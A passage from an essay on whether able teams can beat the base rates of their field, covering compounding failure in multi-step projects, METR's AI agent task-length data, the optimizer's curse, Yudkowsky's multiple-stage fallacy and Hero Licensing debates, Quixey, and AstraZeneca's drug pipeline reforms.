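A strong agent may also find a way around a physical limit. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that computers were about 100,000 times less energy-efficient than brains. They expected at most a hundredfold improvement within 15 years, partly because transistors were approaching limits set by semiconductor physics. But they were very unsure how much computing AGI would need, and their main range ran from a ten-thousandth of what a brain does to 10,000 times what a brain does. With good enough algorithms, AGI might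 need so little computing that the limit on transistors wouldn't matter.

Rivals limit how much ability can raise the odds because they improve too. The sceptic in *Hero Licensing* points out that a website with 500,000 Harry Potter stories can have only one most-reviewed story. If every author became twice as good, there would still be only one. Rivals may also respond to an agent's success. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought war would become more likely if the United States invented human-level AI, because a country such as Russia might fear for its exports and military power. A strong agent can therefore face opposition that weaker agents never provoked, so the weaker agents' record would not include it.

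### Long chains of steps

If a project has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each independently fails with probability *p*, the whole project succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that a step fails | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% |

Halving the failure rate of each step from 5 percent to 2.5 percent makes a 20-step project 1.7 times as likely to succeed and a 100-step project 13 times as likely. Ability therefore makes the biggest proportional difference to long projects, though a team twice as reliable as its rivals will still usually fail at them.

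The philosopher Toby Ord found a similar pattern in AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The research organisation METR had tested them on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in the time a person would need. If *T* is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is

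0.5^(*t*/*T*)

So *T* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula also implies that an agent can manage an 80 percent success rate only on tasks about a third as long as *T*, and 99 percent only on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the tests, had a *T* of 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80 percent success rate on tasks of 19 minutes. METR's estimate for that rate was 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that the agents were bad at recovering from mistakes.

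People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their errors, but he also warned that pooling people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

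Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a more flexible formula in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*). The scale *s* sets how long a task the agent can handle, and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is lower and rises if *k* is higher. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. If an agent succeeds half the time at some length, its chance at twice that length is 25 percent under constant risk, 35 percent with a *k* of 0.6, and 41 percent with the human *k*.

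In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that he had probably been wrong about constant risk and noted that METR's curve fitted slightly better than Hamilton's. The two curves are nearly the same around 50 percent success, but Hamilton's implies that the tasks an agent can do with 99 percent reliability are only a twentieth as long as METR's implies. We can therefore learn little about when agents can be trusted from tasks they complete about half the time.

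Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that no such curve can establish that the risk falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90 percent chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10 percent chance for a hard one. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall after the first hour, although it is constant for each kind of task.

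Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task. If the risk falls as the agent works, succeeding twice should be less likely than succeeding once at the longer task, because the agent has to get through the risky early part twice. For the strongest models in METR's data, Zhao found that two successes were typically only about as hard as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. This suggests that the risk rises during a task.

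Zhao found no clear evidence of falling risk for any model, but the evidence for rising risk is less secure. Zhao had to assume that long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the result for the strongest models disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed completing.

Risk could rise because mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that this happened in roughly 20 percent of failed runs on a test of general assistance, 33 percent in simulated shopping and 48 percent in simulated household tasks. The paper acknowledges that deciding which steps were wrong was subjective.

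Repairing mistakes has the opposite effect. A team that makes an error in 5 percent of steps but fixes half of them in time does as well as one that errs in 2.5 percent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that success on long tasks depends increasingly on the software around a model that catches and repairs errors. In one comparison it describes, GPT-3.5 was right 66 percent of the time and corrected 27 percent of its errors. The strongest model was right 94 percent of the time but corrected only 17 percent of its errors, perhaps because they were harder to notice. The stronger model still ended up with far fewer errors, about 5 per 100 answers compared with 25.

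### Choosing the project that looks best

An able team can also choose which project to attempt, and may avoid some that are doomed. But choosing the project with the highest estimated value tends to favor projects that have been overestimated. Suppose a company is deciding between two projects, each really worth $100 million, and its analysts are equally likely to value each one at $80 million or $120 million. The company picks the project with the higher estimate. Three times out of four, at least one estimate is $120 million, so the chosen project's estimate averages $110 million. The company should therefore expect the project to be worth $10 million less than estimated, even though its analysts are unbiased.

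Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The overestimate grows with the number of options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures for equally good options whose estimates have independent errors of the same typical size. On average, the best-looking of two options is overestimated by 0.56 standard deviations of the error, and the best-looking of ten by 1.54. So if ten ideas each have a 10 percent chance of success, and estimates of that chance have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the best-looking idea will seem to have about an 18 percent chance.

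Better judgement reduces errors in estimating how good an idea is, but people with better judgement may also consider more ideas. Someone who halves their errors but chooses among ten equally good options instead of two will, on average, overestimate the one they pick by more than before.

The effect is smaller when one option really is better. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, choosing the highest estimate picks the best option 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the 0.22 in their original paper after a reader found an error in their simulation. If all the estimates share the same mistake, such as a wrong oil price, choosing among them adds no further bias.

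Choosing the highest estimate is still sensible when all the estimates are equally reliable. When they aren't, a wild guess about an unfamiliar project can easily be higher than careful estimates of ordinary ones. Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior beliefs about such projects, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. Like Kahneman and Tversky's correction, this moves a forecast back towards the average. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where the prior beliefs should come from. For a project with many predecessors, the base rate is an obvious place to start.

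### Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying stages

In *Hero Licensing*, the sceptic breaks the success of the fictional Yudkowsky's story into stages. He gives an 80 percent chance that Yudkowsky stays enthusiastic, 50 percent that he writes fast enough, 25 percent that he gets the story he imagines onto the page, and 50 percent that he learns fast enough to overcome his weaknesses:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.05

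Yudkowsky replies that the stages aren't independent, since an enthusiastic writer is more likely to write quickly and to learn. Each probability should therefore assume that the earlier stages have gone well. If the writer is fast enough 60 percent of the time when he stays enthusiastic and 10 percent of the time when he doesn't, his overall chance of writing fast enough is still 50 percent. If the later stages are linked in the same way, the calculation might become 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 15 percent, without changing the overall chance of any stage. Given only the sceptic's four figures, the answer could be anywhere from 0 to 25 percent.

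People also repair things that go wrong. If Yudkowsky could rescue half of the failures at each stage, the original 5 percent would become 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.625 × 0.75, or 32 percent. There may also be more than one way to succeed. Even without those rescues, a second, independent plan with the same 5 percent chance would raise his chance of success to almost 10 percent.

Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. He thinks people avoid giving very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. In his example, car mechanics asked separately about a dead battery, a faulty alternator and bad spark plugs give probabilities that add up to more than the probability they give for electrical failure as a whole.

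The main example in Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50 percent chance, for a total of about 2 percent. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74 percent. One surprising nomination doesn't prove that 2 percent was unreasonable, but Trump's early wins were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had assumed.

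Differences in ability can make this error very large. Suppose a tenth of teams fail 1 percent of steps and the rest fail 10 percent, for an average of 9.1 percent. Nearly 4 percent of teams would finish a 100-step project, almost all of them from the stronger group, but a calculation using the average failure rate would put the chance below 0.01 percent. A team that has completed 50 steps is about 93 percent likely to be from the stronger group, and its chance of completing the rest is about 56 percent.

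### The defence of stages

Yudkowsky had also criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death, would allow them to be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had estimated the chance of success at each stage assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, he thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a society able to create one would probably have cheap computers. He saw only one plausible route to revival. He agreed that it's hard to imagine how much several surprising successes would change one's mind, but argued that listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go too smoothly.

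Kaufman pointed out that businesses successfully predict how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step. They can measure how many people who complete one step also complete the next. The 6.7 percent approval rate for new drugs is also calculated by multiplying the rates for each stage. It is accurate because those rates were measured rather than guessed, and each covers only drugs that passed the previous stage.

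Some good forecasters use stages even when they have to guess. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting team that Tetlock co-led, recalled that its top forecasters did so all the time. Sanders, who has won or placed highly in several forecasting competitions, worked with Allyn-Feuer to multiply the probabilities of ten stages, which gave a 0.4 percent chance of their kind of AI by 2043. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a low answer, but argued that they had adjusted each probability for success at the earlier stages and defined the stages broadly enough to cover other routes.

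Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's answer is still very sensitive to small errors in the same direction across their ten probabilities. The typical probability is about 58 percent, and raising it to 79 percent would multiply the result by 25, to 10 percent. They say that getting above 10 percent would require probabilities that feel unreasonably high, but Yudkowsky argues that people's feelings about what is reasonable are unreliable here.

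The same problem came up in a later argument about AI risk. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages and got a 2.6 percent chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours, would kill everyone or take control from humanity. He said he had taken the earlier stages into account, and that people also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, an AI alignment researcher, replied that people who intend to account for earlier stages don't necessarily do it well, especially if they fall back on general uncertainty at each stage. He imagined someone who gives humanity a 99 percent chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years. This implies a 63 percent chance of extinction within the century, even though the yearly estimate sounds cautious.

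*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternative routes can make success look too likely. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one works. If each route's true chance is 2 percent, that chance falls to 18 percent.

Splitting an estimate into stages can show where people disagree, even when the final number is unreliable. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* compares two sets of estimates for the same three premises about AI, one implying a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and the other 77 percent. With a gap that large, it makes more sense to argue about the premises than the arithmetic. Someone who claims an unusually able team will beat the base rate can likewise say which stages its ability will improve, and others can check those stages against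 the record.

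## What happened when the argument was about one person's projects?

In 2013 several people who knew Yudkowsky argued about how much his record should count. Peter Hurford, who was comparing charities, started the discussion on LessWrong with a post titled *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded, hoped to create Friendly AI, meaning AI more capable than people that would reliably act in humanity's interest. Hurford asked where the estimate of a medium chance came from and what would count as success.

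Yudkowsky replied that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, though he would also be content if others used MIRI's work after MIRI had closed. His main reason for hope was that almost nobody else was trying, so one more person's effort could make more difference than it would in a crowded field. A user called roystgnr answered that the lack of other efforts was excellent evidence that MIRI's work wouldn't be redundant, but no evidence that anyone could solve the problem. Another user, Furcas, expected MIRI to make progress but not to succeed, because it would get only one attempt and was racing researchers with an easier task.

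When Furcas pressed him, Yudkowsky said that people sometimes do the impossible and that he didn't know how to estimate how likely that was. He called his approach "heroic epistemology", then suggested "antiantiheroic" as a better word, because he was mainly rejecting the modest view. He thought people should stay engaged with the problem itself rather than spend effort on whether they are allowed to expect to do better than their reference class, because engaging with the problem is how they learn more and notice opportunities. In practice, he asked whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, or a plan that didn't rely on someone else performing a miracle.

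Someone can answer those questions by comparing plans, without knowing how likely any plan is to work. But Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, pointed out that MIRI was asking for other people's money. A donor needs at least a rough idea of each option's chances to choose between MIRI, work on engineered pandemics and a fund that invests money for later. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, worried that Yudkowsky was justifying his plans with a new theory of knowledge that few people had examined. Dai added that work on Friendly AI might do harm by speeding up AI in general, so a small chance of success wasn't enough to justify it.

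### Would the same rules have ruled out Apple?

Yudkowsky said he knew of no even-handed rule that would forbid humanity's survival without also ruling out Apple and Google. He thought the people who applied such rules would also have told him he couldn't do the three to five lesser "impossibilities" he had already done. One was writing a hugely popular Harry Potter novel that drew mathematical prizewinners to MIRI.

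Shulman answered in the same thread that forecasters could start with the success rates of startups and adjust them for the founders' experience and the opinions of leading venture capitalists. If they knew the founders, they could add facts that are hard to fake, such as what colleagues thought of them. He believed this would have given Apple a medium chance of doing quite well and a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 of enormous success. Apple's greatest success came much later, after Steve Jobs had left and returned, and long after his co-founder Steve Wozniak had left. Google's founders committed fully only when they had a search algorithm that impressed investors. Yudkowsky had also chosen both companies knowing how they turned out.

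If 5,000 startups each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of enormous success, we should expect about five to achieve it. Apple and Google are therefore evidence against a critic who says that something can't happen, but not against one who says that it probably won't. Shulman's figures for Apple are no better tested, though, because he also chose them after the fact.

Shulman thought a forecaster should expect better than ordinary results from some people. Before Facebook existed, Mark Zuckerberg had more potential as an entrepreneur than anyone else Shulman knew, and the evidence implied an expected fortune of hundreds of millions of dollars. Zuckerberg could still have had a high chance of never becoming rich, since a 1 percent chance of $10 billion is worth $100 million on average.

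Another of his examples was a young person who went to Eton, earned a first-class degree in politics, philosophy and economics at Oxford, led the Oxford Union and then became a party adviser. Suppose those facts raise the person's chance of becoming prime minister from one in a million to one in 100. That multiplies the odds by about 10,000, which is two-thirds of the way to even odds on a logarithmic scale, but 99 out of 100 such people will still never be prime minister.

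Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the easiest achievement that his view ruled out, so that they would know if it had failed. He argued that anyone who calls an event nearly impossible and then sees it happen should doubt the method behind the forecast. Shulman thought a surprising success would mainly change his opinion of Yudkowsky and of the problem, not of whether statistics apply to the world. As tests, he suggested that independent AI experts judge the results of MIRI's workshops, as far as possible without knowing whose they were, or that MIRI list its goals for the next one, three and five years and let him pick one to forecast. Yudkowsky considered academics terrible judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence, and the two did not agree on a test.

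### What does one surprising success predict?

Wei Dai proposed that when someone succeeds at something "impossible", we should expect more successes from them at about the same difficulty, in related fields that use similar skills. Their chance of solving a much harder problem, or one that needs very different skills, also goes up but stays low.

Shulman agreed that repeated successes point to ability rather than luck. Suppose most people succeed at a certain kind of feat 10 percent of the time, and one person in 1,000 succeeds 80 percent of the time. Someone who has succeeded at three out of three is about 34 percent likely to be that rare person, and someone who has succeeded at five out of five is 97 percent likely. If the five successes came with two failures, the probability drops to 62 percent. The strength of the evidence from Yudkowsky's record therefore depends heavily on whether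 he had done three "impossible" things or five, and on how often he had failed.

Shulman said Yudkowsky had had plenty of failures. Yudkowsky had tried a book on rationality, written exercises and the novel, and Shulman thought most of his methods had wasted time and money while one had worked. When Yudkowsky said he would go ahead and let people explain his success afterwards, Shulman replied that Yudkowsky also said this before he failed. Shulman thought the mix of successes and failures was about what one would expect from someone with Yudkowsky's exceptional verbal ability.

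Even someone whose ability is certainly one in 1,000 may have little chance of doing something far harder than what they have already done. Shulman thought that being as productive as Einstein or John von Neumann would not make someone likely to succeed at Friendly AI. He thought even 10 percent was far too high an estimate of MIRI's chance of preventing an otherwise certain catastrophe, but he thought MIRI was worth funding at much lower odds.

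MIRI's chance of making the difference depended on many separate questions, such as how hard AI was to build, how competent other researchers were and how much a small team could do. Shulman also noticed that Yudkowsky's answers nearly all made MIRI more important, while other people's answers were mixed. He took this as a sign of possible bias, but acknowledged that he and the others might be biased towards respectable opinions.

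### The novel

Yudkowsky set the dialogue *Hero Licensing* in 2010, when he was starting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He wrote most of it in 2014 and published it in 2017. By 2014 the novel had at least 15 million page views and more reviews than any of the other roughly 500,000 Harry Potter stories on its website. Fans had translated it and made an audiobook, and a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad had come to MIRI workshops because of it. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's fictional self gives the novel a 10 percent chance of doing at least that well, and the sceptic, Pat Modesto, gives it 0.1 percent. Those are odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 999, which differ by a factor of 111.

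Besides multiplying the stages of success, Pat reaches a low figure by counting rivals. Of the 500,000 stories, Pat dismisses 90 percent as bad and 90 percent of the rest as uninspired, leaving 5,000. If Yudkowsky can reach the top tenth of those, he has a 1 in 500 chance of being first, which competition from other websites lowers to 1 in 1,000. This treats the best 500 authors as equally likely to win. A masked visitor from 2014, evidently an older Yudkowsky, is close to tears imagining a world with 1,000 stories as good as his. If one author is far better than the rest, that author's chance is much higher than 1 in 500 and the others' chances are lower, but we can't identify that author by counting stories.

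The fictional Yudkowsky gets his 10 percent by imagining bets. He would gladly bet on himself at 20 to 1, and would start to feel nervous about offering someone else 4 to 1. He settles near the geometric mean, about 9 to 1. To show that he can judge such odds, he mentions a test in which he gave 90 percent confidence ranges for ten questions, and nine contained the right answer. A perfectly calibrated person would get exactly nine right 39 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an overconfident person whose ranges were right only 70 percent of the time. The result therefore favours good calibration over that level of overconfidence by about three to one, but the questions had nothing to do with novels.

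Most of the gap therefore has to come from what he knows about the book, which he can't yet show anyone. Pat objects that valid evidence can be shared, and that inventors of crank physics theories also have reasons they can't explain. The fictional Yudkowsky answers that a sceptic would be unpersuaded whether or not the book was going to succeed, so Pat's doubt isn't evidence either way. His older self quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who privately predicted that his unfinished book would transform economics and added that he couldn't expect anyone to believe it yet.

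That reply addresses the doubt but doesn't supply the missing factor of 111. Suppose Pat's 0.1 percent is the right starting point and any author who was going to win would feel as sure as Yudkowsky did. His confidence would then raise the estimate to 10 percent only if fewer than one in 100 of the other authors felt the same way. Such confidence is probably more common than that. But the fictional Yudkowsky also has a specific theory of why other writers' clever characters are unconvincing, and he is writing unusually fast.

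One reader commented that Pat had overlooked how well the work was going. This reader would doubt a physicist friend who claimed to be able to solve a famous problem, but would take the claim seriously if the friend already had a solution in mind and was making good progress on the details. Another reader noted that outsiders can't verify such a report. Someone replied that although anyone can say their work is going well, not everyone does. The report is therefore some evidence, and its strength depends on how many people writing unsuccessful novels would say the same.

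Pat thinks Yudkowsky should doubt his judgement because he has so many rivals. Yudkowsky replies that he has read the best-regarded stories, so he learns nothing more about the competition from the number of authors. That is a good reason to trust his view of the competition, but it doesn't show that he can compare those stories fairly with a book that is still mostly in his head.

Yudkowsky attributes Pat's low estimate to status. Pat asks whether Yudkowsky has written fan fiction before, knows its awards or has consulted its leading authors. The answer to each is no, and he knows books four to six only from the films. Pat would give an established fan author one chance in ten and the novelist Neil Gaiman two in three. Yudkowsky calls this asking to see his "hero license", as if people needed high standing to claim a good chance of doing something impressive.

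In the dialogue, a passer-by called Maude Stevens insists that contributing to AI safety must be harder than writing popular fan fiction. Pat thinks the opposite, because far more people write fan fiction. The older Yudkowsky says that each is guarding the status of the field that impresses them. He agrees with Maude that AI safety is harder, but his reason is that a theory of safe AI has to satisfy many strict requirements at once, whereas many possible books could become the most popular.

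Even if Yudkowsky is right about Pat's motives, the estimate could be correct. A fan author's standing partly reflects how good their earlier stories were, and earlier success predicts later success, as it does for founders. Pat and Maude are also Yudkowsky's inventions, so their quarrel illustrates his theory but doesn't test it. Still, one reader realised after finishing the dialogue that they had never honestly estimated whether their own creative ideas might succeed, because they hadn't felt allowed to. If advice to be modest has that effect, people may miss good projects without ever looking at the evidence.

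The dialogue's other complaint is that these arguments distract from the work. A juggler shouldn't wonder mid-act whether she only thinks she can catch. Defending a decision also makes it harder to reverse. Yudkowsky's older self recommends avoiding any thought that predictably won't have helped if the project succeeds. Pat objects that such thoughts help people avoid projects likely to fail. Pat has the better argument here, because a rule that considers only success leaves out every reason to stop. Ignoring those reasons risked little with a novel that Yudkowsky wrote in his spare time and meant to drop if it didn't work. MIRI had more to lose because it employed people and spent donors' money.

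The same issue had caused some friction in the 2013 thread. Shulman recalled Yudkowsky saying he needed to believe in success to work well, but Yudkowsky was sure he had never said it. Anna Salamon, a colleague, vaguely remembered him saying it would be hard to do the best research while expecting a 1 percent chance of success. She added that he had never openly endorsed holding a false belief.

### When did anyone make the forecast?

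A success is 100 times more likely under a 10 percent forecast than under a 0.1 percent forecast. If both sides had written down those figures in 2010, the novel's success would have been strong evidence for Yudkowsky's way of estimating. But he says in introducing the dialogue that it never took place, and his older self admits he didn't think about the novel in those terms at the time. The older self also says that someone who worked out the 10 percent afterwards would worry about hindsight bias.

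Shulman had raised this problem four years before the dialogue appeared. When Yudkowsky offered the novel as a success that ordinary forecasting would have missed, Shulman asked when Yudkowsky had predicted it, and said he didn't remember hearing such claims until it was clear that readers wanted more. Shulman added that he already knew how well people received Yudkowsky's writing, so he might not have given a figure as low as Pat's. If a critic had said 2 percent, the success would favour the 10 percent forecast by only five to one.

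If the forecasts were on record, it would matter less that the one successful project was picked out of many. Someone who gives each of ten projects a 10 percent chance should expect at least one success 65 percent of the time, while someone who gives each a 0.1 percent chance should expect one only 1 percent of the time. At least one success among the ten would therefore still favour the first forecaster by about 65 to one. Without a record, nobody can tell which forecasts to compare.

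### Quixey

Yudkowsky's other example was Quixey, a startup building a search engine for mobile apps. He had thought it was doomed because the idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, MIRI's former president, had said it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. In 2013 Yudkowsky declared Vassar right, and called the judgement final because Quixey had already gone further than he had thought possible.

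Later that year Quixey raised $50 million in a round led by the Chinese internet company Alibaba, according to Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017). It raised another $60 million in 2015 at a valuation of about $600 million. But the technology fell behind schedule and the company missed its sales targets, according to Business Insider's *The young CEO of Quixey, a startup that raised over $84 million*, published when the board replaced Kagan as chief executive in 2016. By then Google and others offered tools for linking to pages inside apps, and Quixey had turned to advertising.

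Quixey also fell out with Alibaba, which had become a major customer as well as an investor. Quixey believed Alibaba owed it about $37 million, while Alibaba said Quixey hadn't met the terms of their contract. They settled for $10 million in cash and a $30 million loan that effectively let Alibaba veto new investment. In early 2017 other investors agreed to put in about $10 million, but Axios reports that Alibaba blocked it. Quixey closed soon afterwards, having raised more than $130 million.

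Whether Vassar was right depends on what counts as success. Kagan repeatedly persuaded prominent investors to back him, which few founders manage. But his company closed, and Yudkowsky's first doubts about the idea seem closer to right than his later conclusion. Ability may not have been the whole problem, since Alibaba reorganised after going public in 2014 and Quixey had to deal with different people. A more able founder might have avoided depending so heavily on one partner, or might have run into the same trouble.

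The failure is strong evidence against the claim that Kagan was very likely to build a lasting business, but only weak evidence against a more moderate claim. If his chance of success had been 95 percent, his chance of failure would have been 5 percent. If his chance of success had been 20 percent, his chance of failure would have been 80 percent, so the result favours 20 percent over 95 percent by 16 to one. With a 40 percent chance of success, he would still have had a 60 percent chance of failure, so the result favours 20 percent over 40 percent by only four to three.

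Vassar's skill at spotting founders is just as hard to judge from one case. Shulman had heard him praise several people and projects in similar terms, and most hadn't done as well as Quixey. Yudkowsky had heard him praise only one other person that way, and argued that Quixey's progress would have been surprising even if Vassar had praised ten. Without a list of everyone Vassar had praised, neither could work out how often he was right. Business Insider also notes that Kagan had been on MIRI's board, so he was hardly a random founder.

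Two cases, the novel and Quixey, would be too few to decide between the two methods even if someone had recorded proper forecasts for both. If one forecaster gives 50 ambitious projects a 10 percent chance each and another gives them 1 percent each, the first expects five successes and the second expects none or one. A record of that size would usually show which forecaster was closer. Shulman's offer to forecast MIRI's goals could have started such a record.

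MIRI's own chance of success, which Hurford had asked about, is even harder to score. MIRI (2024) thought it very unlikely that researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. This is much gloomier than the outlook Hurford had asked about, but it doesn't show that the earlier estimate was unreasonable, because a project with a medium chance of success can easily go badly. The gloomier outlook does fit Wei Dai's rule, which implies that a hit novel should have raised expectations for Yudkowsky's next novel far more than for Friendly AI.

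## Have organisations beaten the failure rate of their field?

We can learn more about ability from a company that runs dozens of projects than from one novel or one startup, because we can compare the company's success rate before and after it changes its methods. But a higher rate doesn't always mean the company got better at the work. Suppose a drug company starts 100 projects and 10 succeed. It could roughly double that rate in at least four ways.

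| What the company changes | Projects | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better execution: it does the same projects better | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Cheaper retries: it gives each failed project one more independent attempt | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Earlier stopping: it drops 50 hopeless projects before the count begins | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Easier problem: it switches to projects that succeed 20% of the time for anyone | 100 | 20 | 20% |

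An organisation can beat the failure rate of a given task only by executing it better. Retrying gives it more chances to succeed, but each attempt is as likely to fail as before. If a drug company stops 50 failing projects earlier, it saves money and still produces the same ten drugs. A company that switches to an easier problem succeeds no more often than its rivals would on that problem.

### AstraZeneca's drug candidates

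Between 2005 and 2010, 59 percent of the drug company AstraZeneca's projects passed Phase I trials, compared with 48 percent for the industry, according to BioPharma Dive. Only 15 percent then passed Phase II, compared with 29 percent for the industry, and 60 percent passed Phase III, compared with 67 percent. Multiplying these rates gives AstraZeneca a 5 percent chance of getting a drug through all three phases, and the industry 9 percent.

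The high pass rate in Phase I was part of the problem. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) describes an internal review which found that the company had judged research teams by how many compounds they had in testing, which gave them a reason to push forward any compound that met minimal standards. One project had seven back-up drugs, and all seven failed because of the same toxic effect. Back-ups that similar are worth little more than a single attempt. In 40 percent of the projects that closed because the drug didn't work, the team lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target (the molecule it acts on) to the disease or a well-tested animal model.

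The review *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) sets out five criteria for a drug candidate: the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. Paul Morgan, who worked on drug safety at AstraZeneca, explained them in slides for the conference *Improving Productivity in Pharmaceutical Research and Development* (2015). The target should have a strong link to the disease, and enough of the drug should reach the tissue where it has to work. The harmful dose should be clearly higher than the helpful one. Researchers should know which patients are most likely to respond, and the drug should offer something that future rival treatments won't.

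The share of candidates that got from selection to the end of Phase III then rose from 4 percent in 2005–2010 to 19 percent in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* (2018) compares this with an industry average of 6 percent. AstraZeneca calculated the figures itself, for one of its several research units. Clinical trials usually take eight to ten years, so few drugs can have completed them between 2012 and 2016, and the 19 percent presumably combines results from different drugs at different stages. The company started from unusually bad years, so some improvement was likely without any reform, but regression toward the mean would only have brought the rate back towards 6 percent.

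Much of the rise seems to have come from dropping weak candidates. PharmaTimes reports that the number of molecules the unit was studying fell sharply, while the number entering Phase III stayed the same. If a company gets four successes from 100 candidates and later gets four from 21, its success rate rises from 4 to 19 percent, but it produces no more drugs. Choosing which candidates to drop still takes skill, because a company that dropped 79 of its 100 at random would expect to keep only about one of the four successes.

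Some compounds also began failing earlier, before they were counted as candidates. Morgan reported that the share of candidates lost to safety problems before human trials fell from 27 to 12 percent, which by itself would multiply the overall success rate by about 1.2. AstraZeneca had begun looking for such problems earlier, including in animal tests before it chose a candidate. A compound that fails those tests never becomes a candidate, so it doesn't lower the success rate.

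Other drugs failed later but still sooner than they might have. Preclinical tests suggested that one, AZD3839, could disturb the heart's rhythm. Researchers watched for this in an early human study, calculated that the safety margin was too small, and stopped development. AZD3839 still failed, but it cost much less than it would have if it had failed in Phase III.

Choosing different targets probably helped too. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* reports that in AstraZeneca's review, 73 percent of Phase II projects whose target had a genetic link to the disease were still active or had succeeded, compared with 43 percent of the others. The odds of being active or successful were therefore about 3.6 times as high with a genetic link, though some of the active projects may have failed later. *ct-validation* cites a broader estimate that genetic support makes a drug 2.6 times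 as likely to get from Phase I to approval. Even if none of AstraZeneca's old candidates had such support and all of its new ones did, a factor of 2.6 would raise the success rate only from 4 percent to about 10 percent.

The new candidates may also have been easier in other ways. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) points out that AstraZeneca's data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a better test. Selecting patients also makes the problem easier. AstraZeneca designed AZD9291 for lung cancers with a mutation that makes them resistant to older drugs. In an early trial, tumours responded in 59 percent of 157 patients with that mutation. Most patients with lung cancer don't have it, so a trial in all of them would probably have had a much lower response rate. But the chemists still had to make a drug that attacked the mutated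 protein and largely spared the normal one.

AstraZeneca changed its targets, patients, safety tests and computer models at about the same time, so we can't tell from its figures how much each change contributed. *Six decades of evidence* makes this point about the company's use of animal testing, but it applies equally to the choice of projects.

AstraZeneca looks less successful when compared with other companies. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted 17 approvals from the 129 substances it tested between 2006 and 2022, or 13.2 percent, slightly below the 14.3 percent average for the 18 large companies. These figures may not show later progress, because they include the bad years before the reform and cover the whole company. The reform may well have made AstraZeneca competitive after a period of weak performance, but the evidence that it made the company three times as good as its rivals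 comes from AstraZeneca itself.

### SpaceX and its rivals

SpaceX's first rocket, the Falcon 1, failed 25 seconds into its first flight in 2006. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tale of Falcon 1*, the second flight separated its stages but did not reach orbit, and the third failed during separation. A review board then examined how the company prepared its launches and recommended significant changes. The fourth flight put a dummy payload into orbit in September 2008, and the fifth launched a Malaysian satellite the following July.

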